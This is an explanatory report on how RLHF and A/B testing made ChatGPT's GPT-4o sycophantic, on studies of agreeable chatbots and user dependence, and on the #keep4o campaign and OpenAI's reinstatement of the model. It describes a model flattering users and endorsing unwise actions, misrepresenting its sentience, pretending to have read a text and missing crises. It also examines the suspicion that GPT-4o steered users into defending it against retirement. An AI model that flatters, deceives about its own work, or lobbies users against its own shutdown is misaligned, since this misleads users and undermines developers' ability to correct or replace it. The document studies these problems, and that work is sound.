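Training then adjusts the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the original model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise to about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot agrees 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time, even though users only slightly preferred agreement.

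*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, this depends on whether answers that endorse the user's view also tend to get higher scores. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that don't, and reduces it if they score lower, perhaps because the raters punish errors.

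OpenAI's explanation of the April update fits this account. The company combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, and it said that its primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers an agreeable answer's score by 0.3 and user feedback raises it by 0.2. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower overall. If it has 70%, the agreeable answer scores 0.05 higher. The two effects cancel out at 60%, so an engineer who raised the weight past that point to make ChatGPT more helpful would also make it more sycophantic.

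Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Millions of comparisons will average out random mistakes, but they will also give a more precise measure of any bias that most people share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar point about paid raters. Companies often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree, so when working conditions push all of them the same way, the shared bias passes the check.

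The A/B test comes last, and it could either correct the bias toward flattery or add to it. Unlike a rating, which records how a person felt on reading one answer, return rate reflects what they did afterwards. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice and later regrets it may stop using ChatGPT, and a long enough test would detect that. But if people come back for approval whether or not the advice was good, the test will favor the flattering version again.

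### Experiments on agreement and return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on this point, three in all, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them.

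In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions. One version treated whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified, and the other treated it as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so its agreeableness was not exaggerated.

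Participants then rated how likely they were to use the model for similar questions in the future, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the live conversations, the agreeable version scored 0.61 points (13%) higher. The gaps in the two imagined disputes were 0.83 and 0.96 points. Across the three experiments, people also rated the quality of the agreeable version's answers 9 to 15% higher. Where the paper gives percentages for trust, trust in the agreeable version was 6 to 8% higher for its competence and 6 to 9% higher for its morals.

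In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers also made the reply either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This difference in style had no significant effect on whether people expected to come back. The result suggests that people return to a model because it takes their side, however it phrases things, even though GPT-4o's admirers talk so much about its warmth. But one short reply to an imagined problem is a poor test of warmth, since many people who grew attached to GPT-4o had talked to it for months.

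The comparison group is a more serious limitation. The other chatbot told people they were in the wrong, rather than just withholding flattery, so some participants may have been avoiding a scolding rather than seeking praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five further studies, four of which included a neutral chatbot, again based on GPT-4o. To make it neutral, they had the model answer normally and then used a second pass to strip out any validating language. (Cheng and Lee are also authors of this paper, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.)

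In one study, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots were unlabeled and came in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants therefore tended to prefer agreement even when the alternative was polite neutrality, though almost half did not choose the agreeable chatbot.

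Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of the five studies, which lasted three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions. From the start, people in the agreeable group felt more understood than those in the neutral group, and that feeling grew faster. The study also measured, on a seven-point scale, how willing people were to ask friends and family for advice and how willing they were to ask the chatbot. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller in the agreeable group than in the neutral group.

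About 16% of the people with a chatbot failed to finish, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three styles. If agreement made people come back, one might expect fewer of them to drop out of the agreeable group. But participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all the sessions, which gave them a good reason to return to a chatbot they disliked. ChatGPT's users get no such payment, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

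Ibrahim and colleagues also picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because agreeable and neutral answers differ most there. Many people use ChatGPT to draft emails or look things up, and agreement may make little difference to whether they return. So even a strong effect among people who want personal advice might raise OpenAI's daily user count only slightly.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, had a more mixed result. Users trusted an empathetic version more than a plain one, but the plain version did well in their weekly ratings, especially on how engaging they found it. The study is about warmth, not sycophancy, because an empathetic coach can still tell people to walk more. It is a reason to doubt that a kinder tone always leads to more use.

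All of these measures are closer to return rate than to time spent. Some evidence on time spent comes from real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed the logs of users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages. They also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience or told the user that something had grand significance. The cause could run in either direction, since a person already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to continue it and to steer it towards romance.

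### The OpenAI–MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT team published their survey and month-long trial of ChatGPT users in March 2025. They wanted to learn whether ChatGPT's new, more human-sounding voice affected people's emotional well-being. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the voice made no difference. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes stood out instead. The heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content, and sometimes included pet names or talk about whether the AI was conscious.

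This pattern has at least three possible explanations. Long hours with a chatbot may leave less time for friends and sleep. People who are already lonely may turn to ChatGPT because it is always available. Something else, such as losing a job, may make a person unhappier and also give them more time to chat. These can also combine, as when a lonely person talks to ChatGPT, sees less of other people and becomes lonelier.

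To tell them apart, researchers would need to assign people at random to heavier or lighter use and compare the groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no such assignment. Everyone in the trial was supposed to use ChatGPT daily, but some used it much more than others. Randomly assigning people to a voice can show how it affects them, but it does not make heavy users comparable with light ones.

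Following people over time only partly helps to separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, and 439 people completed the second survey. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at first were more socially engaged with them later, and sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Because the use came first, the later drop in well-being is less likely to have caused it, but some people's well-being may already have been declining when they took the first survey.

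The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to a style of chatbot, not to an amount of use. The agreeable chatbot left people no happier or unhappier than the others did. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they spent as much time with other people.

Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI considered the MIT work too small and not rigorous enough. Doubts about causation were reasonable, but the safety researchers had used the work to make a modest proposal, that ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team. OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

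### Evidence that flattery drives people away

HH is the most obvious counterexample to the idea that validation always increases use. Within hours of its release, users on social media were mocking ChatGPT for calling them geniuses, and OpenAI gave up on HH by the end of the weekend. A company that cared only about use would have kept HH if its validation had increased use.

The people who complained may not have been typical of the people in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and people who write about AI models online notice changes in tone that others miss. Public ridicule can also hurt a company before it affects the number of users. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which Altman said had also become too flattering. It kept GG to preserve that version's gains in math, science and coding. GG caused no comparable backlash,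 which suggests that users resist flattery when it becomes ridiculous and otherwise tolerate or enjoy it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests a similar limit. It simulates a user who knows that a chatbot may be flattering them and updates their beliefs logically. When the chatbot flatters too much, this user soon detects it and grows skeptical. The simulation tracks the user's beliefs, not whether they come back, and real people are less logical. Still, it shows why milder flattery might be harder to resist than HH's.

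Users disagree about the value of validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them. Some people said that praise for everything had made ChatGPT's feedback worthless, and some lost motivation when they realized that their confidence had come from flattery. Others valued the validation and compared it to established methods of psychotherapy. A model that pleases the second group may lose the first, and an average return rate would not show these effects separately.

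The figures on app use after July 2025 are harder to interpret. They come from Apptopia, which estimates mobile app use from a panel of more than 15 million people and sells the data to investors. TechCrunch reported on them in October, and Grant, Apptopia's head of research, set them out in *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*. In the United States, time spent in the ChatGPT app peaked at 28 minutes per user per day on 30 July and had dropped 27%, to 20.5 minutes, by late October. Among Generation Z it fell from 31 minutes to 18. Grant's companion article, *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, adds that people were opening the app less often and that the worldwide number of daily users had stopped growing in early September.

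Grant dates the slowdown to mid-September and points to competition from rivals. GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, had arrived more than a month earlier, eight days after the peak. If the switch to GPT-5 had caused the slowdown, the figures would be good evidence that validation keeps people in the app, but the delay makes that less likely. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, drew many users to the Gemini app from the end of August, and Meta added a feature called Vibes to its AI app in September. The share of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity, an AI search app, doubled between July and October, though it remained small. Apptopia's later data also fits this explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

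The drop may have other causes. Young people may have had more free time in July than in October. GPT-5 may have answered some questions faster, in which case less time in the app would be a good sign, as OpenAI said it could be. The choice of dates also exaggerates the drop, since any comparison that starts from the highest day on record will show a decline. Apptopia's figures cover only the mobile app, so they exclude people who use ChatGPT in a browser at work.

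Comparing free and paying users would help show whether losing a validating model drove people away, because free users lost GPT-4o permanently in August while subscribers had it back within days. If it did, time spent should have fallen further among free users than among subscribers who switched back. Grant's articles do not include that comparison, but OpenAI has the data to make it.

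## Who asked for GPT-4o back, and why?

The people who protested in August 2025 most often wanted GPT-4o back because they were emotionally attached to it. Others had built their work around the model, thought GPT-5 was worse, or objected to a company taking away something they had chosen. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who posted in public, so it is a poor guide to what the hundreds of millions of other ChatGPT users thought.

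Attachment is also different from wanting emotional validation, or having one's feelings affirmed. A person can grow attached to a chatbot because of its humor, shared projects or habit. The studies mostly counted attachment, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether users wanted validation.

### The August protest

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. They came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories of content it fit. Of these posts, 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model and 192 (13%) described depending on it for work; 93 did both. More than half the posts fit none of the categories. Among the 611 that fit at least one, two-thirds expressed attachment.

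Many users who were attached to GPT-4o wrote about it as a particular person. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one said of a companion. They praised its warmth and nonjudgmental support, which is close to what critics mean by validation. Users who relied on it for work had different complaints. One called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business", and others found GPT-5 less creative. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction because it noticed symbolism and irony without being asked. The user complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read the story.

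Lai also concludes that OpenAI's removal of the choice of model helped turn individual grievances into a collective demand. A program searched the posts for words about lost choice and about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 15% of the posts that did not explicitly describe a loss of choice, 31% of those that did, and 52% of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". Language about grief and friendship was not clearly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai's conclusion is plausible, but 31 posts is a small sample, and a person who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights.

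The reasons people gave also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, almost all from X. Attachment was the main content of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers were more likely to joke, insult or criticize how OpenAI runs its platform. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define the self through relationships, but the study does not test that explanation. The attachment percentages are probably too high for both languages, because Naito put each post in a single category and chose the more emotional one when a post was ambiguous. A post about losing both a friend and a work tool could easily be counted only as attachment.

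A hashtag that means "keep 4o" disproportionately attracts people who feel strongly about the model. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, partly avoided this bias by analyzing a general Reddit forum about ChatGPT. In the week after GPT-5's launch, they found 1,332 posts complaining about the change. At least 406 of these (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, such as companionship, therapy or grief. In an industry report they cite, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues. Posts and messages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who engaged emotionally with ChatGPT were far more likely than others to complain.

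### The longer campaign

The protest continued after the reinstatement. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) gathered 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to classify by main theme.

| Main theme of the post | Share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it | 15.3% |
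| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organizing the campaign | 10.9% |
| Users' rights and the governance of AI | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to the model's behavior, such as routing | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

About 40% of the classifiable posts gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, and a post could count towards two reasons. Attachment again led by a small margin, with trust and the relationship with GPT-4o at 37% of the posts that gave a reason. The other reasons were the model's conversational style and the quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%), the lack of an equal replacement (28%), the public interest (25%), and personalized help and a shared history of working together (11%).

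The demands were even less focused on the model itself. Among posts that demanded something, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

GPT-4o mini classified the posts. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, where a human coder agreed moderately well with the majority of five AI models. The order of the top few themes could change with a different coder. Posting also peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, so the figures are better evidence about a campaign that had spent months developing its arguments than about the users who won the reinstatement in August 2025.

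### What the posts cannot show about other users

None of these percentages is an estimate of how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. If attached users were ten times as likely to post as other people who missed the model, Lai's 27% would correspond to fewer than 4% of everyone who missed it. Nobody knows the real ratio. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch had little reason to use the hashtag.

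A few people also wrote a large share of the posts. Accounts averaged about four posts each in Lai's sample and ten in Wu's. Lai points out that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or outrage, and Wu notes that the reasons people give in public may not be what motivates them.

A representative survey would avoid much of this. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Social use of AI is therefore common well beyond the protest. But the survey took place in May 2026, after GPT-4o's retirement, and did not concern that model in particular, so it cannot show how many people wanted it back.

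### Did GPT-4o help write the protests?

Some observers suspected that GPT-4o contributed to the campaign to save it, or even that it steered users into defending it. A competing explanation is that upset users who already wanted the model back asked it for advice, as they usually did, and that it suggested arguments and wording as it would have for any other complaint. That would explain why its style appeared in their posts.

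The order of events supports the objection, at least for August. Most people who protested on 7 and 8 August were protesting because GPT-4o had disappeared from their accounts, so they could no longer ask it for help in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to restore the model before these users regained access. The suspicion is more plausible for the following months, when subscribers could talk to GPT-4o every day and knew that OpenAI might withdraw it.

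The researchers inferred people's feelings from their words, so even innocent help with drafting is a problem for the studies. If GPT-4o turned "I'm annoyed that it's gone" into a eulogy, a researcher would count it as grief. Dai and colleagues found that long, poetic passages written by AI were common enough on Reddit to form their own category, which began to grow in the summer of 2024. Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated, but Lai kept posts from automated accounts, and none of the studies measured how much of the protest a chatbot had drafted.

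### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that complaint by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a small version of GPT-5). A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The users portrayed included a grieving person, a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old who had harmed themselves. Each model answered each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total.

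Another AI model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the preceding conversation into account. They included empathy (recognizing and validating the user's emotions), crisis detection (noticing signs of danger and responding suitably), and advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical questions to professionals).

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
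|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115), and the newer models scored slightly higher in the mental health conversations. The clear changes were in safety, where the newer models were better at noticing a crisis and somewhat worse at holding back advice. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o averaged 9.68.

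The averages don't show how low GPT-4o's scores fell at some points. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and the model failed to recognize the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. With the retiree, who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10.

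Keeman and Keeman think people felt that something had gone mainly because GPT-4o was less predictable. Its scores for crisis detection varied more than twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, and people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moments. A few very perceptive replies could therefore make GPT-4o seem more understanding than a model that was good every time. They also suggest that users took GPT-4o's consistent refusal to give medical advice as a sign of care.

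The scores do little to support the first explanation. The scale ends at 10, so a model that averages 8.4 can vary that much only if it sometimes scores very low. The wide spread in crisis detection therefore reflects failures more than brilliant replies. Empathy scores varied only a little more in GPT-4o than in GPT-5-mini, and they varied most in o4-mini, which nobody campaigned to save. Keeman and Keeman respond that few people talked to o4-mini as a companion.

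A simpler possibility is that the test removed the difference users had noticed. Every model received an instruction to "be warm", which ChatGPT's users had not necessarily given. The models also had no memory of earlier conversations, and the test used GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for most people. A user who had talked to GPT-4o for a year lost running jokes, pet names and a familiar way of writing, none of which a scripted ten-message chat would capture.

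The scoring also has weaknesses. The tool belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models scored so close to the maximum for empathy that the tool may not separate good replies from excellent ones. The study did not score sycophancy. It is good evidence that a newer model can respond to feelings as well as GPT-4o did when told to be warm, but it does not show that GPT-5 felt as warm in ChatGPT, or that the protesters imagined the change.

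### What users say GPT-4o did for them

Some users credit GPT-4o with keeping them alive. "It saved my life," a woman called Mimi told TechRadar in *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026). She said that Nova, a companion she had created with the model, had helped her reconnect with people, take better care of herself and her home, and start new projects. She also used it for "body doubling", or having company while doing a task that is hard to start alone. One post that Lai quotes says that GPT-4o rescued its writer from anxiety and depression.

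Some people grew attached to ChatGPT without having sought company from it. BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) describes Rae, who asked ChatGPT for advice on diet, supplements and skincare after a difficult divorce. She fell in love with the persona it took on, whom she called Barry.

Reports of benefits are common on Reddit as well. Dai and colleagues found that about 20% of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy told a personal story of its good effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Mental health featured in 14% of such success stories before GPT-4o's release and 41% afterwards. Posts about therapy and posts about companionship mostly came from different people, so "emotional use" covers at least two groups. Complaints that the model had recently got worse appeared in 6.6% of companionship posts and 1.0% of therapy posts, presumably because people who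 want support can accept a changed model more easily than people who want a particular companion.

There are plausible reasons for the benefits. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed for *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thinks a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills, or track their thoughts as they would in a journal. Research on companion chatbots in general is mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites some experiments that found less loneliness and some studies of conversational AI that found fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, but also other work that raised concerns about dependence.

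Mimi's account can't prove that GPT-4o caused her recovery, since people also recover for other reasons and another chatbot might have helped her as much. But her account is specific, and most of what she describes is the opposite of emotional reliance.

### The harm of sudden removal

Removing GPT-4o could itself harm users who were attached to it. "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most healthy people would cope with losing a favorite chatbot, but that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. Earlier, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, its users held digital funerals, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026).

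Do and colleagues tried to measure the effect across platforms by studying 19 occasions when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. In about seven million Reddit posts and comments, they compared the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after. They used programs to detect language associated with anxiety, stress, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and checked for wider trends in forums on unrelated subjects. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2% would afterwards.

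The increase in suicidal expression was considerably larger when a company cut off or severely restricted the relationship, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as continued access to the old version or a way to export conversations. Some effects, including stress, faded over the following days.

These estimates are uncertain. The range for suicidal expression after a typical change includes no increase, and the study does not give separate results for GPT-4o. A rise could also mean that distressed people posted more, not that anyone became more distressed. Still, it is fairly easy to warn users before a change. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users no such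 warning in August 2025.

Harm from removing a model is a reason to withdraw it gradually, but it isn't evidence that the model was good for people, because losing something they depend on hurts them whether or not it was helping.

### Should attached users' preferences count?

People usually know their own lives better than a company does, so their choices are normally some evidence of what is good for them. Attachment weakens that evidence. A user who had grown attached to GPT-4o would probably want it back whether it was helping them or making them more isolated, so an observer can't tell from that wish which was true.

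GPT-4o's training makes the problem worse because it rewarded answers that users preferred, and people can prefer an agreeable chatbot without finding its advice more useful. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, and considered the attachment itself a safety concern. Naito argues that once many people are attached to a model, they experience even a justified safety change as the loss of a companion, so companies may keep risky models running longer than they should. On this view, developers and governments need to act before the attachment forms.

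This argument would also discredit the wishes of anyone who resists losing a friend, a church or a dog, and nobody thinks those wishes are worthless. Defenders of GPT-4o told The Guardian in February 2026 that criticism of relationships with chatbots is a moral panic. In Wu's corpus, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to how others portrayed the campaigners, for example as addicted or delusional. Some people may have lost touch with reality while talking to GPT-4o, while others may have found it more attentive than GPT-5 and been better off for it. Both groups would be angry at its removal, so anger alone is no reason to assume that someone had lost touch with reality.

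The comparison with friends is limited because a friend does not become likable through a company's tests of which version people prefer, and does not charge $20 a month. What users say still matters, but these differences are a reason to look for other evidence as well. A user who says "I want it back" gives little evidence that the model serves their interests, but a relative could confirm a claim such as "I see my family again." Researchers could also ask former users, some months after they lost the model, whether they still want it, and give more weight to a preference that has outlasted the habit of using it.

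Some protesters appealed to their freedom to choose rather than to the model's benefits. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. Adults are generally free to make choices that may be bad for them, so this argument holds even if attachment distorts their judgment. It is weaker as a claim against OpenAI, since a right to choose among the models on offer does not oblige a company to offer one forever. It also does not cover children, or people in a crisis that the model might fail to detect.

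Mimi accepts that building such an emotionally close system carries risks. She told TechRadar that companies should address them with stronger safeguards, age controls and clearer limits, instead of blaming the people who became attached. Such protections would be a reasonable basis for keeping the model, but many campaigners wanted fewer restrictions. In Wu's corpus, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed OpenAI's interventions in the model's behavior, a category that includes its safety mechanisms and the routing of sensitive conversations to other models.

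## Was the reinstatement a response to commercial pressure?

Commercial pressure probably helped bring GPT-4o back, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI was losing much money without it. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users and said the model's future would depend on how much they used it. A company worried about losing customers might well do both. But OpenAI had also botched a launch, interrupted people's work and taken away a choice, and it had reasons to fix those problems regardless of their effect on revenue. By January 2026, subscriptions from people who still chose GPT-4o each day made up roughly 0.1% to 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

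### Four explanations

OpenAI may have restored GPT-4o to keep its subscribers. Plus subscribers pay $20 a month and can cancel at any time, so removing a model they loved was likely to make some of them leave. Neither Altman nor Turley gave this as the reason in their public remarks at the time.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was repairing a bad launch. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that users complained about GPT-5's mistakes on basic tasks as well as about losing older models. In a post on 8 August, which Willison reproduces, Altman promised GPT-4o's return alongside several other fixes, such as adjusting how the router chose between models and making it easier to ask for the slower reasoning model.

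OpenAI may also have wanted to respect users' choices. Altman told reporters a week later that the company would "try to let users use it the way they want", according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. He made an exception for people in a fragile mental state, whom he did not want ChatGPT to exploit by accident.

The last explanation is that people needed time to move their work. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said that some Plus and Pro users had asked for more time to move "key use cases, like creative ideation". In the same sentence, it said that these users preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth, which is a reason to keep the model rather than phase it out. Altman had also stressed work the previous August. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he called it a mistake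 to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows".

All four explanations can be partly true, and they overlap. Fixing a launch and giving subscribers a choice are also ways to keep them. For OpenAI's critics, the important question is whether the company would have done the same with no income at risk.

### What Turley and Altman said

Turley gave the fullest explanation on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge, four days after GPT-5's launch. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Heath asked him whether OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to save money. Turley said it "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He said OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler, because most people find it tiring to choose a model for each question. It had kept the old models for Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, because it expected its most demanding users to be on that plan.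 He said its mistake was not realizing how many of them were on cheaper plans.

Turley also said use of ChatGPT was growing well. Heath asked why, in that case, OpenAI would pay to run the old model again. Turley answered that a good product has to serve both the average person and the "power user", and that chasing short-term numbers is usually "a way to run a product into the ground". He was denying a short-term commercial motive, but a company that wants to keep its customers for years could give the same answer.

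He was less comfortable about attachment. He said he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model, and that someone calling ChatGPT their only and best friend "feels like a side effect". He said OpenAI would study what people liked about GPT-4o and bring its warmth to GPT-5. But he also said of GPT-4o that he would "love to keep it around" unless OpenAI found a major reason to retire it.

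Turley argued that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT: "the product is free, and if you like it, you subscribe." That is a fair point about time, but it also means that OpenAI earns more when people like the product. Some users liked GPT-4o very much, so the subscription model gave OpenAI a reason to bring it back even if the company had no interest in how long they talked to it.

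Altman discussed the episode on 14 August at an on-the-record dinner with about ten reporters in San Francisco. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would be happy with a better model, and had not considered that some people had formed a parasocial relationship with the old one (a one-sided emotional bond, like a fan's with a celebrity). Altman said that they were "a very small percentage" of users. When asked whether he had grieved for GPT-4o himself, he said, "I had not an ounce of that."

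It is odd that OpenAI overlooked these relationships, because Altman had written a few days earlier that it had been "closely tracking" attachment for about a year. Turley's remarks to Heath may explain this. He said that OpenAI had worried that people would rely too much on AI in general, and that their loyalty to one model over another surprised him.

Altman put the share of users with unhealthy relationships to ChatGPT at "way under" 1%, according to Roytburg. Zeff (2025) comments in *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* that less than 1% could still be tens of millions of people, but 1% of 700 million weekly users is only 7 million. Most of those 7 million would have been on the free plan, though even a tenth of that number would be a lot of customers if they paid.

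Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reports that Altman expected some AI companies to design their products to hold people's attention. "We are not going to do that," he said. He thought companies that were behind in attracting users would be the most tempted, because doing so was the easiest way to catch up. OpenAI was far ahead in August 2025, so by Altman's reasoning it had little need to do this. Its lead shrank over the following months, and by October Turley had declared a code orange about growth.

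Both men were trying to limit the damage from a bad week, so what they said about their own motives is weak evidence compared with what OpenAI did.

### How well the explanations fit the facts

A fact helps decide between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the others. The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly each explanation predicts what happened.

| Fact | Keeping subscribers | Repairing the launch | Respecting choice | Time to move work |
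|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only paying users got GPT-4o back | Strongly | Weakly | Not at all | Weakly |
| Altman promised to "watch usage" | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly | Moderately |
| GPT-4o came back to Plus before other old models | Moderately | Moderately | Not at all | Weakly |
| OpenAI set no end date | Moderately | Weakly | Strongly | Not at all |
| Altman promised it within about a day | Moderately | Strongly | Weakly | Moderately |
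| Some users said they were leaving | Strongly | Moderately | Weakly | Weakly |
| Daily use reached new highs | Weakly | Moderately | Moderately | Moderately |

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users had also lost it, many of them had used no other model, and they too had work to move to a new one. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to respect people's choices, it would have had the same reason to give the model back to free users.

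However, OpenAI already treated old models as a paid extra before the protest. In *GPT-5 and When Your Favorite AI Dies*, Stern reports asking at a press briefing on 6 August whether people could still use them. A spokeswoman told her that Pro subscribers could for now, and that OpenAI planned to withdraw the models after 60 days. The reinstatement extended access from the $200 Pro plan to the $20 plan. Although the rule that only paying customers could use old models is commercial, OpenAI did not invent it to calm angry subscribers.

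A shortage of computing power is the best non-commercial reason for leaving out free users. Altman said at the dinner that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models, and offering a model to tens of millions of people takes much less computing power than offering it to 700 million. But OpenAI could have given free users a few GPT-4o messages a day, as it had before GPT-5, so the shortage better explains why it limited access than why it required payment.

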